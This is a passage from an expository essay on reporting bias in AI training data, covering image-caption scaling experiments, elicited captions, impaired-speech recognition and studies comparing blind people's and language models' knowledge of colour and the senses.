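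The text also covers other years and countries, so the individual ratios mean little, but the differences between them are huge. An aeroplane crash received about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Official death records allow a similar comparison. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes earlier research which found that newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent deaths.

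Balancing the groups in a corpus does not correct this distortion if every group shares it. Suppose that carers everywhere bring a glass of water 200 times for every night of crisis, and later write about half of the crises and one in a thousand of the glasses. For every crisis that happens, the text contains 0.5 mentions of crises and 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 mentions of water. Crises are then 2.5 times as common as water in the text, although water is 200 times as common in life. If a developer gives Telugu carers ten times the weight, their mentions of crises and water both rise tenfold, and the ratio is still 2.5.

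Groups differ in some of what they leave unwritten, though, because what is too obvious to mention in one place may need explaining in another. An Indonesian might never write down when to open a present, but a foreigner who has just opened one at the wrong time might. More varied authors could recover some of what each group takes for granted about itself, but they would add little about what people everywhere take for granted, such as breathing.

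A model may also infer what people leave out. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that "both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on the typical colours of objects, which people rarely state. Earlier studies found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated this bias in text, but the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some of it. Both are now obsolete, but the newer Llama 3 70B still had trouble with colour in Xu and colleagues' tests.

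Such inferences work best for facts that hold nearly everywhere. The fact that people sleep every day is not enough for a model to infer how a carer sleeps when she is listening for her father's breathing.

### How much talk goes unrecorded

If conversation counts as text, as Grieve and colleagues hold, a rough calculation shows how little of the world's text any corpus contains.

*Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell and colleagues, 2025) estimated daily speech from 631,030 short recordings of 2,197 people. Men spoke an average of 11,950 words a day and women 13,349, or about 12,650 for a population with equal numbers of each. Individuals varied widely, and according to The Psychologist, the participants came from only four countries. The world has about 8.2 billion people, counting the 6 billion online reported in TVBEurope's *ITU: Three-quarters of the global population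 is using the internet* and the 2.2 billion offline. At 12,650 words each, they would speak about 10^14 words a day.

Corpora are measured in tokens, so the word count has to be converted. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* puts the English part of FineWeb at about 11.5 trillion words, and Oepen and colleagues count 17 trillion tokens in it, or about 1.5 tokens per word. The ratio differs in other languages, but not enough to matter here. People therefore speak somewhat more than 10^14 tokens a day, while HPLT 3.0 contains 3 × 10^13. The world's speech in one day is several times larger than the whole corpus, and its speech in a year is on the order of a thousand times larger.

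The stock of public text is harder to estimate. Common Crawl has collected over 300 billion pages in 15 years. At about 1,000 tokens a page, the average in HPLT 3.0, that is 3 × 10^14 tokens, including many duplicates. Common Crawl leaves out most books and anything behind a login. People speak something like a hundred times that amount in a year.

The amount of unrecorded talk is a poor measure of the information lost, because most talk is repetitive. People greet the same colleagues, ask what is for dinner and tell a story they have told before. In information theory, a word that a listener predicts with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of 0.99 carries about 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. A model might learn very little more from a day of predictable talk than from an hour of it.

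Repetition does carry information about how often things happen. Someone who heard every conversation in the daughter's house would learn that she spoke about water many times a day and hardly ever about death. Even with recordings of those conversations, developers who delete duplicates to make training more efficient would discard some of that evidence.

### Finding something to compare the data with

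An auditor can call something under-represented only after establishing how much of it there should be. For languages, this means counting speakers, but EleutherAI warns that one of its two sources tends to count first-language speakers, while the other often includes people who learned the language later. Establishing the right amount is harder for African American Language, because many African Americans also write in mainstream English, and a census of people does not show what share of American writing should be in the variety. More generally, Grieve and colleagues argue that compilers need to know what varieties a language contains before they can build a corpus that represents it.

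Surveys can supply a benchmark for some activities. *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (2026) compared location data from mobile devices with the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day. The time devices recorded at restaurants and cafes differed systematically, across the hours of the day, from the time people said they had spent eating out. The survey was weaker for gyms and grocery shops, because few respondents reported going to either at any particular hour. An auditor could similarly compare the hours people spend nursing relatives with the amount of text about nursing.

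Few benchmarks exist for what people feel or understand during an experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, nobody could have looked up how common it was, and an audit of newspapers from the time could not have listed it as missing. An experience that has a name may still never have been counted. If an auditor found that one in twenty written accounts of a parent's death mentioned relief, that might be far too few or about right, depending on how many bereaved people feel it. A survey of bereaved carers would help, but it would count only those willing to tell a stranger they had felt relieved.

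## Experiments that add larger, more varied or specially collected data

An audit can show what is scarce in training data. To find out whether adding more of it would improve a model, researchers train models that differ only in their data, then test them on whatever was scarce. Google DeepMind has done this with 100 billion captioned images from the web. Smaller experiments have used captions that people wrote on request and recordings of people whose speech is hard to understand.

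### Ten times as many images

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs of images and their accompanying text from web pages. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They then drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs and trained separate models on the full collection and each sample.

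The models are of a type called SigLIP. One half of each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training adjusts both halves so that an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The trained model can then label a photograph by choosing the candidate label whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. The researchers trained models of three sizes, the largest with about 600 million parameters.

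Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model trained on 100 billion pairs saw each pair once and a model trained on 1 billion saw each a hundred times. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computation and differed only in how many distinct pairs they saw. Telugu makes up about 0.036 per cent of the collection, so each model saw roughly 36 million Telugu examples. In the smallest set these were about 360,000 pairs repeated a hundred times, and in the largest they were all different.

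Increasing the data from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion made no significant difference on 15 established tests, most of them centred on Western images (p = 0.9, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra data had no effect). Scores on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly (p = 0.002). In one of these tests, the model has to work out where each picture in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, was taken. The middle-sized model's accuracy on it rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. The table gives some results for the largest model, in per cent.

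| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet, an established test | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Finding an image's Telugu caption | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Finding an image's Māori caption | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Naming objects in the poorest homes | 32.3 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Naming objects in the richest homes | 64.5 | 66.9 | 66.1 |
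| Preferring the label "male" to "female" for a random image | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

The smaller sets are random samples of the largest, so all three have about the same proportions of everything. Adding data increased the number of Telugu captions a hundredfold without changing their share. This explains much of the table. The model improved at tasks for which the smaller sets contained too few different examples. Its tendency to choose "male" probably reflects proportions in the data, which stayed the same. The researchers also tested the models on photographs of men's and women's faces, using pairs of labels such as "nurse" and "doctor", or "secretary" and "manager". The associations between gender and occupation were no weaker with 100 billion training pairs than with 10 billion. Meng's identity implies something similar for surveys, where collecting more replies through the same channel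 does not change the bias.

The gap between rich and poor homes hardly changed either, going from 32.2 percentage points with 1 billion pairs to 32.1 with 100 billion. Wang and colleagues report that the largest dataset tended to reduce disparities between groups, and the gap between world regions on another set of photographs did narrow slightly. But a model can get better at guessing which country a kitchen is in without getting much better at recognising the stove in it. People in the poorest homes are also among the least likely to put pictures of their kitchens online, so even a crawl ten times larger may contain few such pictures.

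### A floor that moved

The researchers fitted a curve of the same form as *G* = *c* + *a*/*n*^*b* to their results, where *c* is the error that remains however large *n* becomes. Because they counted repeated examples in *n*, *c* is the error that would remain if a model trained indefinitely on a fixed dataset. For the largest model trained on 10 billion pairs, the estimated *c* for locating Dollar Street photographs was 56.4 per cent. The same model trained on 100 billion pairs had already reached an error of 53.7 per cent.

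The 56 per cent floor in the first curve applied to that dataset, not to web images in general. Adding new pairs lowered the floor, which is estimated at 52.5 per cent for 100 billion pairs. The experiment cannot establish whether a trillion pairs would lower it further.

The gains may also matter less in a complete system. The researchers connected the image half of their middle-sized models to a language model to write captions and answer questions, and found no consistent benefit from the larger dataset. However, few of those tests concerned cultural diversity. Google has not released the 100 billion pairs, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on newer models with the same data.

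### Filtering images and repeating scarce languages

Developers usually filter web images before training. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues used CLIP, an older OpenAI model, to select 5 billion English image-text pairs in which the text seemed to match the picture. They compared training on these pairs with training on 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. After 30 billion training examples, filtering had reduced the average error on established tests from 23.2 to 22.1 per cent, but raised it on the cultural tests from 49.5 to 55.0 per cent. It also lowered accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs from 27.5 to 17.2 per cent.

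A second filter, which the researchers trained on their own web data, reduced that accuracy further, to 12.2 per cent, so the problem is not limited to CLIP. One likely reason is that a filter can recognise a good match only if it can identify what the picture shows. If it has never learned the name of a regional dish, it may treat a correct caption for that dish as a mistake. The second filter did slightly improve the naming of household objects, and the CLIP filter reduced the preference for "male" from 81 to 64 per cent.

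The team also tried *upsampling*, or showing scarce examples more often than they occur in the collection. Seven languages, including Telugu, Hindi and Māori, together made up 0.8 per cent of the data, and the team raised each to 1 per cent. For the middle-sized model trained on 100 billion pairs, the average error in matching images and captions in these languages fell from 75.0 to 70.1 per cent. In more common languages it rose by only 0.3 points, to 45.8 per cent.

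Upsampling the scarce languages, which raises their share of the data, reduced error for these languages more than collecting ten times as much data did. With 10 billion pairs and upsampling, the error was 72.0 per cent, lower than with 100 billion pairs and no upsampling.

Repetition did little for Māori, which made up about 0.001 per cent of the collection, or roughly a million pairs out of 100 billion. Raising its share of the training examples to 1 per cent meant using each pair about a thousand times, compared with about 28 times for Telugu. The error rate in finding the right image for a Māori caption fell only from 99.6 to 96.2 per cent.

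### What caption writers leave out

Upsampling a language helps only if its captions contain what the model needs to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines information that caption writers seldom include in any language. Someone posting a photo from a stadium may write "at the game today!" but probably won't say how many people are standing behind the field.

The researchers searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned images, for expressions such as "left of" and "under". They read samples of the matches to exclude false hits such as "jeans under $25". They estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions describe where one thing is relative to another. About 0.1 per cent describe what is absent or untrue, 0.2 per cent place the scene before or after some event, and 1.7 per cent state how many objects there are. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears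 in 3.2 per cent.

They tested these four skills in 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images and captions much as SigLIP does. The versions differed in size, length of training and amount of data, which ranged from 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs. Errors fell steeply on ImageNet as computing power increased, but did not fall at all on position and order in time. Counting improved, but extrapolating the curve suggested that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

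Even the largest version did worse than guessing on negation, scoring 13 per cent when guessing would score 25. The model had to choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". The correct caption denied a property the object lacked, and the other three denied properties it had. A model that ignores "not" tends to choose one of the wrong captions, because they name properties visible in the photo.

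Rarity alone does not explain these failures. Real descriptions of position make up a larger share of LAION than Telugu does of Google's collection, yet more data helped with Telugu and not with position. The datasets and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the training method suggests a reason. A model trained to match the caption "a cat under a table" to one image among thousands can usually do it from "cat" and "table", so ignoring "under" rarely leads to a wrong match. More captions of the same kind would therefore do little to teach it what "under" means, whereas it cannot match Telugu captions without learning some Telugu.

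The researchers also tested a version of OpenCLIP whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. If speakers of different languages left out different things, this version should have done better than the English-only one. It scored lower on position (27 per cent against 31), order in time (52 against 59) and counting (23 against 43). It scored slightly higher on negation (16 against 12), but both scores were worse than guessing.

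They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out these kinds of information. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence. They also did not report how often the translated captions mention position or number. The counting comparison may be unfair too, because the test was built from LAION captions and the English-only model may have trained on some of the same pictures.

### Asking for what people leave out

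People can easily supply this information when asked. The researchers paid people to caption 100 photographs using different sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing collections. COCO's instructions asked for none of the four kinds of information and told writers not to describe the past or future, while those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for numbers and positions. The researchers wrote a fourth set that asked for all four kinds. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

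| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Asking people to write more was much less effective than asking for something specific. When the researchers repeated the COCO instructions with a 50-word minimum, the share of captions that mentioned position or number roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or order in time. Collecting data this way therefore depends on knowing what is missing.

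Written instructions can also lead people to write text that nobody would otherwise write. A person told to include a negation might write that a picture of a dog contains no parrots. That could help a model learn how "no" works, but not which absences people notice. A caption about a child who is not wearing a seat belt would be more useful for that.

The researchers could not afford to collect enough captions to train a model, so they instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that answers questions about images, on about 26,000 existing examples. About 39 per cent of these involved counting, to match the share their own instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples, 7 per cent of which involved counting, raised it to 50.7 per cent. The experiment showed that people will supply counts on request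 and that counting examples help a model a little. The researchers did not train any model on the elicited captions or test the other three skills this way.

### How current models do on these skills

The newest models in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* already did very well on some of its tests. OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored above 95 per cent on position, and o1 scored 97 per cent on order in time. Claude had the best counting score, 92 per cent. Negation remained difficult, and the highest score was 65 per cent, from o1. All of these models are now several generations old.

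People still do much better than models on newer, harder tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped chasing a bus. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 93.1 per cent for people. It scored 58 per cent on questions about time and causes and 54 per cent on those about physical space. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 per cent overall, so progress has been quick. The 25 models did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

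Some of these failures have little to do with missing training data. When Guo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 software tools to re-examine the images, its score on a subset of the questions rose from 31 to 51 per cent. Its training data had not changed, so it must already have learned much of what those questions required.

Models' accuracy at counting varies widely with the images. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number between about 50 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the images and the method. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), which tested counting objects in videos, it tied with one other model for the best model score, 26.9 per cent, while people scored 90.8. But people could watch for as long as they liked, and the models received only ten frames. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used scenes with mirrors and glass, where one cat may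 appear twice. People scored 97, Gemini 3.7 Flash 36 and GPT-6 Astra 21.

These tests differ from the original ones, and none focuses on negation. They show that current models can answer simple questions about position and number that OpenCLIP could not, but still fail many harder ones. The OpenCLIP curves therefore do not prove that models cannot learn what captions leave out.

Companies keep their training data secret, so it is less clear what made the difference. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash miscounted objects in photographs by an average of 4.4, compared with 16.7 for a specialised counting program. The paper gives exposure to "massive counting-related data" as one likely reason. If that is right, developers overcame the problem partly by collecting the information that caption writers had left out.

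### Recordings of impaired speech

Illness or disability can make a person's speech hard for software to recognise, and ordinary collections of recordings include few such voices. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, records people who have had a stroke and people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, used about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 speakers to fine-tune Parakeet TDT 1.1B, a public speech recogniser from 2024. For 41 speakers who were not in the training data, the share of wrong characters fell from 12.2 to 6.1 per cent.

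Many speakers in the project read the same sentences, so a recogniser can do well by learning the sentences instead of the voices. The researchers checked this with a separate fine-tuned model and 124 new speakers. Errors fell from 16.2 to 2.6 per cent on sentences that also appeared in the training data, and from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent on new sentences. The smaller improvement on new sentences is a better guide to how the system would do in conversation.

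The next table uses only new sentences. It groups speakers by how many characters another recogniser, Whisper large-v3, got wrong.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Parakeet's errors before | Parakeet's errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5–15% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15–30% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning helped most where the recogniser had been worst. The gap between the first and last groups shrank from 49.5 percentage points to 28.7, but nearly a third of the characters in the last group were still wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use the system with that many errors, nor did they test the voice functions of current commercial chatbots.

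*Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024) reports an earlier Google experiment that added about 1,000 hours of impaired speech to about 100,000 hours of other recordings. It separated speakers and phrases more strictly, so none in the test appeared in the added recordings. The share of wrong words fell from 48.1 to 31.3 per cent for people with severe impairments and from 10.7 to 7.3 per cent for those with mild ones. Recognition of typical English speech did not get worse.

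The weight given to the new recordings mattered here too. When the researchers used 100 times the best weight, the error rate for people with mild impairments rose to 15.1 per cent, higher than without the new recordings. On a shared set of recordings, Google's general system got 17.5 per cent of words wrong, while an older, smaller system fine-tuned for each speaker got 11.3 per cent wrong. The general system evidently lacked some information specific to individual speakers, which their own recordings could supply.

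Such recordings can take a lot of effort. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), one person with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, read aloud for 92 hours. The speaker needed long breaks and said the task would have been impossible without software for recording at home.

New recordings also help with languages that have little training data. *WorldSpeech* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo on speech in many languages, and the share of wrong words fell from 55 to 24 per cent in Albanian and from 43 to 18 per cent in Armenian.

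### Comparing the three cases

The pictures and captions that improved Google's image models were already on the web, so a larger crawl could collect them. Captions that state numbers and positions were scarce because writers had no reason to include those details, but people produced them when asked. The speech projects were harder because they needed speakers who were able and willing to record for hours. In all three cases people could supply at least some of the missing data, as the sampling account predicts, but a larger crawl would have been a poor way to obtain the captions or the recordings.

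Every test in these experiments also had an answer that somebody could write down, such as the country where a photograph was taken, the number of cats in it or the sentence on a speaker's screen. None tested experience that people cannot put into words, so the experiments don't show whether more data would help with that.

The speech recordings come closest. A person with cerebral palsy probably could not list all the ways their consonants differ from other people's, but a recogniser can learn many of them from recordings paired with the right words. The recordings contained knowledge that nobody had stated, though the system was trained and tested only on recovering the words. If the father in southern India had slurred speech, similar recordings in Telugu might help software recognise that he was asking for water. His daughter might also hear that he was frightened, which a transcript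 could leave out and still have an error rate of zero.

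## What blind people and text-trained models know about senses they lack

People born blind have never seen a colour, but they have heard sighted people talk about colours all their lives. Comparing them with sighted people is therefore a natural test of how much language can teach about an experience someone has never had. Models trained only on text offer a second test, since they have no senses at all. Jackson's Mary could study a complete science of colour, but blind people and these models have only what others happened to say.

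Experiments suggest that blind people can learn more about visual words from language than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might suppose that the word described how they feel. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, compared how 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people understood verbs of seeing and of light. Both groups treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and both distinguished an intense flash from a faint, steady glow. The two groups' judgments of how similar the verbs were had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

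### Animals that few blind people have touched

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared what 20 blind and 20 sighted adults know about how animals look. Few of the blind participants can have touched an elephant or a shark. Both groups sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers recorded how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results.

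They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words. Sighted participants described their piles, and the researchers calculated the probability that two of the words they used, picked at random, would be the same:

*D* = Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the total number of words and *nᵢ* is how often word *i* occurs. If 15 of 20 people said "white" and 5 said "grey", *D* would be 0.61. The last two columns of the table show how closely a typical individual's piles matched those of the sighted group.

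| Feature | Ease of description (*D*) | Correlation between groups | Sighted individual | Blind individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour. Colour is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have agreed about it most if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. For example, anyone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers. Colour is hard to infer this way, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

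The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half thought that hippos have fur, like most land mammals, and 30 per cent thought the same of elephants. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference also led most blind participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales. Most sighted participants said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

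Group averages made the blind participants' knowledge look more complete than it was. On average, blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size almost identically. But individual sighted participants' rankings agreed with those of a separate sighted group 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for individual blind participants.

### How often people say what is easy to say

The measure *D* shows how consistently people describe colours when a researcher asks them to, but not how often they mention colours unasked. Reporting bias could make these very different. Kim and colleagues considered whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but knew of no evidence that they do.

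Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, used programs that learn about words only by predicting which other words appear near them. The similarities these programs found between animal names partly matched the way blind and sighted people had sorted the animals into piles. The match was much weaker for colour than for shape, even though animal colours are easy to name. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis made a similar point in a letter whose title states that sighted people's language "is not helpful" to blind people for learning typical animal colours. People seldom have a reason to say that elephants are grey.

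Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*. They agreed that language is probably an important source of blind people's knowledge of animal appearance, but denied that blind people acquire it by tracking which words occur together. Lewis and colleagues had asked how blind people learn that ostriches are birds, and found that word statistics also contain much of this classification.

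The dispute over how people learn matters less for what a collection of text has to contain. On either view, a learner can get a fact about appearance from language if people state it or if it follows from other things they state. Animals' colours are often neither stated nor implied. The remedy, as with the details missing from photo captions, is to ask people. A sighted person could give the colours of all 30 animals in a minute or two.

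An older explanation is harder to reconcile with the sampling account. Locke argued that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, having felt shapes before, but not its colour. On this view, a blind person who hears that polar bears are white can only connect one word with another, so the fact is hard to retain or use. Kim and colleagues could not rule out this explanation. But most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which they could only have learned by being told. This suggests they can retain facts about colour that people state often enough.

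### Why stop signs are red

Blind people seem to know more about why things have the colours they do than about which colours those are. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, Barratt (2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet the groups largely agreed on whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour. Both thought two strawberries or two stop signs probably would, and two books were less likely to.

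The researchers then described objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that the inhabitants used for power, so that nobody could answer from memory. Both groups again expected consistent colours in natural objects and in objects whose colour serves a purpose. When asked why objects whose colour serves a purpose have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

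In a later experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Having many colours would help one object in each pair do its job, but would be irrelevant or distracting in the other.

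Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. A typical blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a typical sighted participant. GPT-4's estimates correlated at an average of 0.50 with those of individuals in both groups. When the researchers compared the differences within pairs, GPT-4 agreed more closely with blind people (0.60) than with sighted people (0.23), which they took as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. With only 30 pairs, some of the differences between these correlations could be due to chance.

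The explanations differed more clearly. One blind participant reasoned that fairy-tale books are for children and colours catch children's attention, while a sighted one said that the books at home were colourful. GPT-4 began its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", as a sighted person would, but this misstates where its estimate came from.

Hauptman and colleagues describe this version, gpt-4-0613, as trained only on text. But in their study of 4,442 words, Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that also learned from images. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4's training to settle the question. The experiment did not include any newer model.

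An interviewer who has only an hour with the daughter in southern India could use the distinction between reasons and arbitrary facts to choose questions. Someone who has never nursed anyone could work out that her father needs to be turned in bed, but not that he will drink only from one particular steel cup. Questions about arbitrary facts like the cup will probably add more to a dataset.

### Red is hot and blue is cold

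Many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, looked for a source of these associations in *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for words from the company they keep in text. Researchers can place a colour on a scale from cold to hot by projecting its list, *v*, onto the line between the lists for those two words:

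score of red = *v*(red) · (*v*(hot) − *v*(cold)) / |*v*(hot) − *v*(cold)|

A higher score means that "red" lies further towards "hot". Liu and colleagues found that the statistics of language contain such associations, so blind people could have learned them by listening, though the result does not prove that they did.

Learning from language may also produce a weaker version of the association. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people.

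Word statistics can mislead a learner about ordinary colours because people tend to mention colours when they are unusual. According to Hauptman and colleagues, Liu's team found that some smaller language models gave green as the colour of a banana, an error that blind people do not seem to make. Larger models mostly avoid such errors. GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, a kind of salamander, and can probably name the colours of more animals than most sighted people can.

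### How models rate words for smell and movement

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models how similar the two sensations in a pair are. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six datasets, and their answers about colours reproduced the colour wheel, in which red lies next to orange and far from green. The researchers call such results a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains. A model's failure would not show that the information is missing, since the model may simply not have extracted it.

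Xu and colleagues looked for where language models' ratings of words stop agreeing with people's. They used existing ratings from more than 4,000 people on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is, did not refer to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with parts of the body such as the hands or feet. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words under the same instructions.

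People do not agree perfectly with each other, so the researchers compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely two people agreed. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons | Model matched human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sense nor movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

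All six matches in the last two rows were GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was hardest. People may describe their movements less often than what they see and hear, which the sampling account would predict. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, which is closer to the limit account. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A study of Mandarin suggests that text contains more of this information than the models' own ratings show. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 291 native speakers on 11 scales for the senses and movement. They used simple regression to predict these ratings from numerical representations of the words that a program had learned from text alone. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's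 ratings, and were more accurate for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

An earlier set of human ratings, for up to 664 of the same words, also had an average correlation of 0.62 with the new ones. Although the two figures come from different sets of words, they suggest that predictions from text matched the new ratings about as well as the earlier human ratings did. But the regression needed human ratings to find the relevant patterns. A model that has never seen such ratings may contain the same information without using it when answering questions.

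### Whether training on pictures helps

If text is a poor source of information about sight, training a model on pictures should help. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, assuming that only GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images. For each of the 18 scales, they calculated how closely people's ratings followed their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. The newer models improved most on scales closely connected to sight. The strength of that connection accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's.

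The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways the companies have not fully disclosed, so images may not explain all of the improvement. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. The 30 models they tested included several pairs, each consisting of a text-only model and a version of it that developers had trained further on images. *Grounding* means connecting a word or concept to perception, action or feeling, not only to other words, and training on images is one way to try to do this.

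One test used sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model got a set right if its numbers for "small" were closer to those for "little" than to those for "big", so guessing would score 50 per cent. Opposites are hard to tell apart from context because people use them in similar sentences. Image training made little difference. Mistral-7B scored 67.1 per cent and its image-trained version 66.8. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score, 72.2 per cent.

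The other test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, with no pictures. One asked which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asked whether a person's elbows are higher than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Text-only model | Score | Score of image-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
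| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models, at 69 per cent, while people scored 86. Nearly all the models did worse on questions about sight than on those about the other senses, which is odd if text and images cover sight best. But many of the "visual" questions required some spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look, asking for example what shape a folded rectangle makes or which way a figure 7 faces after a turn.

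These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because rating how visual a word is differs from working out where someone's elbows are. They suggest that adding pictures to a model already trained on text may change its answers to written questions very little. Training on both from the start could have a different effect, which cannot be tested with the paired models. All the models in the table are now old, but GPT-6 Astra still failed many of the questions about physical space in Guo and colleagues' tests, which used images and video.

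### Why models rate words better than they describe them

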